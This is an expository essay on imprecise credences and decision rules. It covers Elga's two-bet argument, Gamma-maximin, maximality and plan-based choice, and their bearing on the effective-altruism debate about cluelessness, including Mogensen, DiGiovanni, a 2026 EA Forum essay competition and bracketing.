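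Gamma-maximin does tell the person to refuse either bet if it comes alone, since the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A and −$7.50 for Bet B. But in the example she knows that both are coming, so she can work backwards from the second choice. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the lowest expected values she will face there:

| | Accept Bet B | Refuse Bet B |
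|---|---|---|
| After accepting Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| After refusing Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

She will accept Bet B if she has accepted Bet A, and refuse it otherwise. Her first choice is therefore between taking both bets, which guarantees her $5, and taking neither, which leaves her with nothing, so she accepts Bet A and then Bet B.

The Sally case is consistent with this reasoning. After refusing Bet A, Sally would refuse Bet B, just as she would if it were offered alone. She accepts Bet B only after accepting Bet A, which changes her position because Bet B now removes the risk of Bet A.

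Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that the escape does not depend on the range from 0.1 to 0.8. If the lowest credence in H is above 0.4, Bet B has a positive expected value on every function, so she will accept it if she has refused Bet A. If the lowest credence is 0.4 or less, the lowest expected value of refusing Bet A is at most zero. The lowest expected value of accepting Bet A is at least $5, because taking both bets guarantees $5 and she will refuse Bet B only if Bet A alone has a higher lowest expected value, so she accepts Bet A. The proof assumes that she knows she will follow the rule at the second choice, remembers what she did at the first, and knows that her credence in H will stay the same. Elga's description of the case does not state all of this, but these are modest assumptions about a perfectly rational person.

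So Gamma-maximin, a rule for imprecise credences, passes the test, although it can require people to pay to avoid free evidence. Someone whose credences in H range from 0.1 to 0.8 will pay at most $10 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true, will not sell one for less than $80, and will neither buy nor sell between those prices. A top buying price of exactly $10 may look as suspiciously strict as the midpoint rule's $45. But the midpoint rule leaves no gap between buying and selling prices, so Gamma-maximin at least preserves a difference between her and someone with a sharp credence.

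Mahtani has a different objection to the escape. Someone offered a 45-cent ticket that returns a dollar if it rains in London at midday on some New Year's Day years from now will probably waver and then decide on a whim. She could easily have decided the other way with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani compares her to someone who glimpses a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. On Mahtani's view, such unstable betting is typical of imprecise credences. But Gamma-maximin escapes only if the person can work backwards from what she will do about Bet B, and she can't do that if she can't predict her own choices.

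This is persuasive as a description of most people, but less so against someone who holds imprecise credences because the evidence is unspecific, since that argument does not involve whims. A person who followed Gamma-maximin perfectly would always refuse to buy or sell across a wide band of prices. Her betting would be stable but unlike that of anyone with a sharp credence.

Mahtani also raises a problem for Elga's own view. If sharp credences are compatible with unstable betting, they do not explain why nobody sensible refuses both bets. If they are not compatible, nearly everyone is irrational, because nearly everyone's betting is unstable. Replying that people merely fall short of an ideal does not solve the problem, because refusing both bets is foolish in the ordinary sense, and a theory of ideal reasoners does not explain why ordinary people would avoid it.

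### Single choices and whole plans

Maximality and E-admissibility still permit a person to refuse both bets if she works backwards. After refusing Bet A, she may accept or refuse Bet B, so she can't predict her choice from her rule alone. Suppose, as in Chandler's proof, that she gives herself an even chance of accepting Bet B whatever she did about Bet A. On the function that gives H a credence of 0.8, accepting Bet A is then worth nothing on average, because she is equally likely to accept Bet B as well, for a sure $5, or to refuse it and hold only Bet A, which is worth −$5. Refusing Bet A is worth $5 on average, because half the time she goes on to accept Bet B, which is worth $10 on that function. Both rules therefore permit her to refuse Bet A, and then to refuse Bet B.

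Chandler points out that a ban on options that are worse in every case would not stop her from rejecting both bets, because she never has a choice between "both" and "neither". At the first bet she chooses between keeping open "both or only A" and keeping open "only B or neither". At the second she chooses between the two options that remain, and neither of those is worse than the other in every case. Chandler adds that if rational people must accept at least one bet under these conditions, this counts in favour of Gamma-maximin and against the two more permissive rules.

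The result changes if she chooses a whole plan before the first bet:

| Plan | Expected value | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Accept only Bet A | 15 − 25p | 0.4 or lower |
| Accept only Bet B | 25p − 10 | 0.6 or higher |
| Accept neither | 0 | never |

"Accept both" is worth $5 more than "accept neither" on every probability function, so maximality and E-admissibility forbid refusing both bets. Both rules permit the other three plans. This is the mixture of strictness and freedom that Elga asked for, and it requires only applying the existing rules to plans instead of individual bets.

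The difficulty comes if she picks "accept only Bet B". Once she has refused Bet A, maximality applied to the remaining choice would let her refuse Bet B too, so she has to stick to her plan, and Elga will bring up Sally's case again. Yet the main premise is itself a criticism of a pair of refusals. Sally's case shows that an earlier refusal does not change what Bet B can win or lose, but it does not follow that the rationality of each choice depends only on what can be won or lost from then on. Philosophers who defend resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, deny that it does, because people who keep to their plans sometimes do better by their own lights than people who reconsider at every step.

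Someone with a sharp credence avoids a hard question about planning, because if she should refuse Bet A given her credence, she should also accept Bet B. This is a real advantage of sharp credences, but people face that question for other reasons too.

Moss offers a way to keep the imprecise credence and still explain what is wrong with refusing both bets. A person with a representor identifies with one of its functions at a time and acts on it, though she may later change her mind and identify with another. If she refuses Bet A while identifying with a function that puts the probability above 0.6, she should accept Bet B unless she has changed her mind. This resembles the narrowing proposal, but the representor stays the same, so putting on a poncho does not make anyone confident of rain. As Mahtani reports, Moss thinks that refusing both bets can be reasonable after a genuine change of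 mind, which typically takes time and some psychological effort. Mahtani agrees but replies that two bets in quick succession on a trivial matter leave no room for such a change. That seems right and fits Moss's account well, since it makes refusing both bets irrational in Elga's case but not necessarily in Levi's cases, where the choices are more spread out in time.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that the problem goes away if an imprecise credence is a case of vagueness. One could develop the idea by supposing that it is vague which sharp credence a person has. On every way of making her credence precise, she ought to accept at least one bet. Refusing both is therefore definitely a mistake, even if there is no definite answer to which refusal was mistaken.

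Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, raise a more basic objection to the argument. They hold that it relies on principles of rationality that are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of decisions without obeying them. They later proposed a weaker standard for free evidence, that a rule should never require the bad choice. Maximality would meet this standard here too, because it always permits her to accept Bet A and then Bet B. Whether that is enough depends on how bad it is for a rule to permit throwing away $5, and many people will feel that a theory of perfect rationality should forbid it.

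### The argument as an answer to cluelessness

The dispute over sharp probabilities has since become part of the debate about cluelessness. On 10 July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted a summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. Grilo agreed with Elga that probabilities should be sharp, and so was not worried by the argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, since that argument relies on imprecise probabilities.

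A commenter named Evan replied that someone who knows both bets are coming has one decision with four options, and can rule out "neither" without considering H. This is the same reasoning as in the table of plans, and Evan accepted that it comes close to the sequence proposal that Elga rejects. Evan thought the remaining gap harmless because a rational person does not abandon a plan without new information. But that assumes she already had a reason to prefer "only Bet B" to "neither". With credences from 0.1 to 0.8 she has none, since some of her probability functions rank the first option higher and others rank the second higher.

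Michael St Jules proposed a reason for accepting Bet A that Elga had not considered, which is that accepting it rules out refusing both bets. Accepting Bet A leads to "both" or "only A", and refusing it leads to "only B" or "neither". Of the four comparisons between these results, one result is clearly better only when "both" is compared with "neither", and this favours accepting Bet A. The other three comparisons give no decisive reason either way, so St Jules sets them aside. The person does not need a plan that she might later want to break, and if she refuses Bet A, she can treat Bet B just as she would if it were offered alone.

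Grilo objected that imprecise credences are supposed to leave Bet A optional. St Jules answered that they do when Bet A is offered alone, but need not when another bet will follow. Grilo also posted an objection written by the AI model Claude, according to which the proposal works only if the agent responds differently to Bet B depending on whether she accepted Bet A, although the two choices are the same in every respect she cares about. But the choices differ, because she can use Bet B to secure $5 only if she accepted Bet A. The Sally case makes a different comparison, between Bet B after a refusal of Bet A and Bet B offered alone.

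St Jules's proposal is weakest where it sets comparisons aside. Maximality does not include this step, and on the probability function with a credence of 0.8, accepting Bet A can have an expected value $5 lower than refusing it, as in Chandler's proof. Still, the extra principle is not obviously less plausible than the claim that everybody should have a sharp credence about everything.

Grilo therefore needs a lot from Elga's argument. The two bets are a strong argument against applying maximality or E-admissibility to each choice separately when the person knows about the whole series in advance. They do not rule out imprecise credences combined with Gamma-maximin or with a permissive rule for whole plans. Even if Elga is right that credences must be sharp, he explicitly allows that the same evidence might permit several different ones. St Jules asked whether imprecision is any worse than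 picking a number because it happened to come to mind. Someone who settles on a credence of 0.3 in H will take only Bet A, someone who settles on 0.7 will take only Bet B, and both satisfy the main premise.

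## Whether imprecision leaves an altruist without guidance

The usual test of what imprecise credences mean for an altruist is a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated bed nets for about $4.50 each, and in 2018 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the foundation saves the life of a child under five for roughly $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States at about $7,500 a wish.

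Peter Singer argues that people who want to do the most good will choose the nets, because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen points out that this holds only if all else is equal. He argues that someone who cares only about the impartial good need not prefer either option.

### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's first premise is that, on any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between two actions comes from their possible long-run effects. He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. On that estimate, changing the risk by one part in ten thousand trillion matters as much as saving a child.

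The second premise is that the evidence about these effects is so poor that a reasonable person's representor will include at least one function on which the wish has the higher expected value. When more children survive, the population may grow, but parents may also choose to have fewer children. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the lives saved, and others find that it offsets them only partly. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good. More people would put more strain on the natural world, but they would probably also produce more inventions, and extra lives worth living may be good in themselves. These effects could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction.

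Mogensen admits that he cannot prove the representor must be this wide. Roger White proposed that a credence should range over all the chances the evidence leaves open, but Joyce found a counterexample much like the urn of biased coins described earlier, where the coin's bias is unknown and the credence in heads should still be 1/2. Philosophers have not agreed on a better principle, so Mogensen's argument "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition". He thinks the intuition is strong and common enough that those who deny it have the burden of proof.

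The third premise is that we cannot rule out maximality. Mogensen claims that every rival rule has drawbacks at least as serious, and that we should therefore avoid conclusions that conflict with maximality, though he does not claim that it is the correct rule. This premise matters less than one might expect, because with only two charities E-admissibility agrees with maximality, and Gamma-maximin may even require funding the wish. The argument depends mainly on the width of the representor, and the premise about that width rests on intuition.

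Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them while taking the long run seriously and not understating our uncertainty. He compares his position to that of a philosopher who rejects a sceptical argument without being able to refute it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the claim that faster population growth makes the far future better, and suppose that nets speed up growth. A donation to nets does 10 units of direct good, plus 1,000 if H is true and minus 1,000 if H is false. The same donation to Make-A-Wish does 1 unit of good and has no long-run effects. If p is the credence in H, then

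EV(nets) = 10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990

Someone with a sharp credence of 0.5 should buy nets, which are worth 10. At 0.49 the nets are worth −10, and she should grant the wish instead. So a sharp credence guides her, but lowering it by 0.01 changes which option she should choose.

Suppose her credence ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The expected value of the nets then ranges from −190 to 210. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both donations, since each has the higher expected value on some of her probability functions. Gamma-maximin requires her to fund the wish, because its lowest expected value is 1, compared with −190 for the nets.

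A third charity, family planning, does 5 units of direct good. It also slows population growth, which does 900 units of harm if H is true and 900 units of good if H is false. The charity's expected value is therefore 905 − 1,800p.

| | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | −190 | 10 | 210 |
| Family planning | 185 | 5 | −175 |
| Wish | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The nets beat the wish when p is above 0.4955, and family planning beats it when p is below about 0.502. At least one of them therefore beats the wish at every value of p in the range, so the wish is now never optimal and E-admissibility forbids it. Maximality still permits the wish, because neither of the other charities beats it on every probability function. Gamma-maximin still requires it.

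Mogensen discusses this possibility. If nets look bad on a probability function because they increase the population, then something that directly slows population growth will look better on that function than a child's day as a superhero. He expects the same to hold for other possible harms, each with its own remedy. But he doubts that suitable remedies exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have done nothing or made things worse. To add such a doubt to the example, suppose the representor also contains a function with p at 0.4 on which family planning has a side effect worth −200. On that function family planning is worth −15 and nets are worth −190, so the wish is best, and this one function is enough for E-admissibility to permit it again.

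The donor could also split her money, which works much like the mixed actions described earlier. If the effects are proportional to the amount given, putting 47% into nets and 53% into family planning is worth between about 6 and 9 on every function. Maximality then forbids the wish, and Gamma-maximin no longer requires it. But only splits that give the nets between about 46% and 49% beat the wish on every function; an even split is worth −2.5 at p = 0.4. A real donor doesn't have a table of values, so she would struggle to find the right split.

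### Permission is not paralysis

Under maximality, the donor in the two-charity case may still either buy nets or grant the wish, but she has no reason, based on the total consequences, to choose one over the other.

This differs from indifference, because if she were indifferent, a small improvement to the nets would make them the better choice. But if the nets did 15 units of direct good instead of 10, their expected value would range from −185 to 215, and both donations would still be permissible. More careful research into how many lives the nets save would therefore not help her much.

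An altruist can still decide on other grounds, such as compassion for children who are dying now or a duty to people in extreme poverty. That is probably enough for most of us, but being unable to show that one charity does more good than another is a real loss for effective altruists. Mogensen expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He is also sceptical that efforts to prevent human extinction avoid the problem, because nobody can observe whether they improve the distant future.

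### Unawareness

In the invented example, only one claim is uncertain, and the donor knows exactly what is at stake. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks our actual position is much worse. He argued this in a series of posts in 2025 and summarized the argument in June 2026 in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*. He uses "unawareness" to mean both that we have never thought of some possible outcomes and that our descriptions of the others are too coarse to evaluate. For instance, "humanity colonises space" covers both wonderful and terrible futures.

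DiGiovanni's argument also has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting this, the opposite, or a tie. Third, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions. It follows that we are never justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds.

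Most of the series defends the last premise. DiGiovanni argues that we can trust our intuitions about a plan if we understand how it works and have often succeeded at similar things. We meet both conditions when crossing a road, but not when trying to influence a civilisation after superintelligence arrives. People who try to improve the long-run future have also repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad, and there are probably more to find.

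DiGiovanni rejects the reply that the considerations we haven't thought of are as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel. Not knowing which way they point, DiGiovanni argues, is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Discovering one of them should also change our expectations about the rest, which would upset any balance.

The most common objection is that we should go with our best guess. One version rests on the fact that we have to do something. DiGiovanni accepts this but replies that being forced to choose does not show that there is an impartial reason for the choice. Gregory Lewis has a better version. Skilled forecasters put precise numbers on murky political questions and do better than chance, so he argues that our guesses about which actions are better are probably also slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to act on.

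DiGiovanni replies that a guess is one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest. Success at forecasting events a year or so ahead gives some support to such guesses. But we may tend to think of considerations because they are interesting rather than important, which could bias our guesses. He thinks it is unclear how to weigh these points, so the guess does not break the tie.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats a hunch as decisive. It will not persuade someone who believes in sharp credences, because she can also assign a number to how much she trusts her hunches. DiGiovanni would call that number arbitrary, and the disagreement about sharp and imprecise credences would then recur over how much to trust hunches.

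### If the conclusion is absurd

Richard Chappell thinks Mogensen's argument refutes itself. He imagines a For Malaria Foundation whose effects are exactly the opposite of those of the Against Malaria Foundation. If we cannot say whether the Against Malaria Foundation does good overall, we cannot say whether the For Malaria Foundation does harm, and a benevolent person might as well support either. Chappell thinks this conclusion is surely false. He is far more certain of that than of any intuition about how wide a representor should be, so he concludes that we should reject the wide representor.

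In the invented example, the opposite of the nets has an expected value ranging from −210 to 190, so maximality does permit it as well as the nets. Mogensen agrees that one of his premises must be false, but he suspects that maximality gives too much weight to the probability functions on which the nets do badly. He still thinks our evidence doesn't rule those functions out.

DiGiovanni rejects this style of argument altogether. We cannot simply see that one action has better total consequences than another, as we might see that cruelty is wrong. Only weighing the consequences can justify that verdict, so if we can't weigh them, a strong feeling about the result doesn't justify it either.

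Chappell's example is powerful partly because deliberately spreading malaria is wrong for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the far future. Without those reasons, it is much less obvious that the far future goes better with fewer cases of malaria. Still, Chappell is right that an intuition about how wide a range of probabilities should be is a weak basis for such a surprising conclusion. It is not unreasonable to be more confident that bed nets do good than that this intuition is correct.

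### The 2026 competition

The argument got its most concentrated criticism during the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, from 17 to 23 August 2026. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports 76 entries to the accompanying essay competition. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, gave first prize to Thornley and second prizes to Magnus Vinding and a writer who uses the name Impartial Partially. They withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. All three judges had written in defence of some part of the argument, so their decision is weak evidence of how a neutral reader would respond.

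Thornley accepts the imprecise credences but denies that they leave us without guidance. As the rescue case showed, for any nowhere-optimal action, some mixed action beats it on every function. An altruist should therefore not take a nowhere-optimal action, and Thornley proposes a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish as an example. Donating $4.99 or $5.01 is also possible. Donating $5 would be best only if careful reflection on our present evidence convinced us that it beats both, perhaps because something special happens at exactly $5, and that seems very unlikely.

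Jim Buhler asked why the test does not equally exclude every donation, whatever the amount or charity. Thornley answered that extreme actions can pass it, since someone who gives away everything cannot give a cent more. But she could give it all a millisecond earlier or later, and Thornley conceded that the test might therefore exclude giving everything as well.

Another commenter found a more serious flaw. If a cent makes no difference, donating $5 ties with donating $4.99 or $5.01, and an action that ties for best on some function is not nowhere-optimal. Likewise, if a donation's value is proportional to its size, a coin toss between $4.99 and $5.01 is worth exactly as much as $5 on every function, so the toss cannot be better. Thornley accepted that the test fails to rule actions out, but still thinks reflection could never lead us to judge the $5 donation at least joint best among everything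 we could do. Thornley admits that this is much harder to check.

Clifton's main doubt would remain even if the test worked. Thornley recommends choosing an action that is better than every alternative on at least one probability function. That action may be terrible on other functions, and Clifton does not want such weak support to override the rest of morality.

Vinding objects to maximality itself. Suppose an action might prevent a group of beings from being tortured for life, and its expected effect ranges, across the probability functions, from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Maximality does not rank this action above doing nothing, because a single function on which doing nothing is better can block that ranking. Yet a tiny piece of evidence that removed the nanosecond would be enough to make the action clearly better under maximality.

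Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. If one action is better on every function, we should fully prefer it. Otherwise, the degree to which we should prefer A to B is

(midpoint of A's range − midpoint of B's range) / (half-width of A's range + half-width of B's range)

In the charity example, the nets have a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 200, and the wish has a midpoint of 1 and no width. The degree is 9/200, or 0.045, slightly in favour of the nets. But if the credence in H runs from 0.39 to 0.6, the nets' midpoint drops to 0 and the result is slightly in favour of the wish. Vinding accepts that comparisons this close may be too vague to settle. Clifton suspects that nearly all important comparisons are like this, because the edges of our representors are so unclear.

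Clifton also objects that the measure violates independence, the principle that adding the same thing to both options should not change which is better. Vinding offers an example with four functions, where Z is some background fact that the choice does not affect:

| | Expected values on the four functions | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −1 |
| Z | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 0 |
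| A with Z | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −1 |
| B with Z | −1, −1, 1, −1 | 0 |

The measure puts A ahead of B by 0.5, but once we add Z it puts B ahead by 0.5. Vinding replies that this may be acceptable, because the same background can affect our expectations about the two total outcomes differently. That is hard to accept in this debate, because almost everything in the universe is background to a donation, and if the ranges include all of it, they become so wide that the degree of preference nearly vanishes. Clifton prefers the midpoint of the differences between A and B, which Z doesn't change, but that measure can rank three options in a circle.

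Vinding's objection to the veto is still a good one, but it does not show that midpoints should replace the veto. It is also weaker where the probability functions disagree widely, as they do about the nets.

### Setting aside what we are clueless about

The remaining response accepts what maximality implies about the total consequences but bases the decision on only some of them. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) call this bracketing in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. DiGiovanni co-wrote the paper, so he has helped develop one of the main ways to avoid his own conclusion.

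In the charity example, the effects fall on the child who might get malaria, the child who might get a wish, and future generations. The nets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second. For future generations, the nets are worth between −200 and 200, so we are clueless about which option is better for them. If we set future generations aside, the nets are better by 10 to 1.

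Bracketing has two versions. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, sets aside those for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the rest. Top-down bracketing looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, the comparison is determinate. Both favour the nets here, but they can disagree. Suppose that an action costs Ann 1 unit for certain. If a certain claim is true, the action also gives Bob 10 and costs Cat 5. If the claim is false, it costs Bob 5 and gives Cat 10. The total gain is 4 either way, so top-down bracketing favours the action. But if the credence in the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.9, we are clueless about Bob and Cat when we consider each separately, so bottom-up bracketing counts only Ann and rejects the action.

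Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason. Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends the bottom-up version, arguing that altruistic reasons come from individual people. On this view, Ann has a complaint against the action, and neither Bob nor Cat has a clear complaint against refusing it. DiGiovanni said that the essay moved him somewhat towards this view. But it is strange for an altruist to turn down a certain gain because they cannot tell who will receive it.

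Both versions can also rank options in a circle, so that A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Someone with such a ranking might give up value for nothing through a series of trades. The paper avoids this with a version of bracketing that applies to whole sequences of choices.

The authors conclude that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits over attempts to shape the far future. DiGiovanni has since become pessimistic that the best-motivated versions of it will guide us in practice. The example treated future generations as a single beneficiary, but they are a huge number of people. Buying nets seems good for some of them and bad for others, and if we have a view about each person, we can't set them aside. We would then have to add up their gains and losses, and we don't know how.
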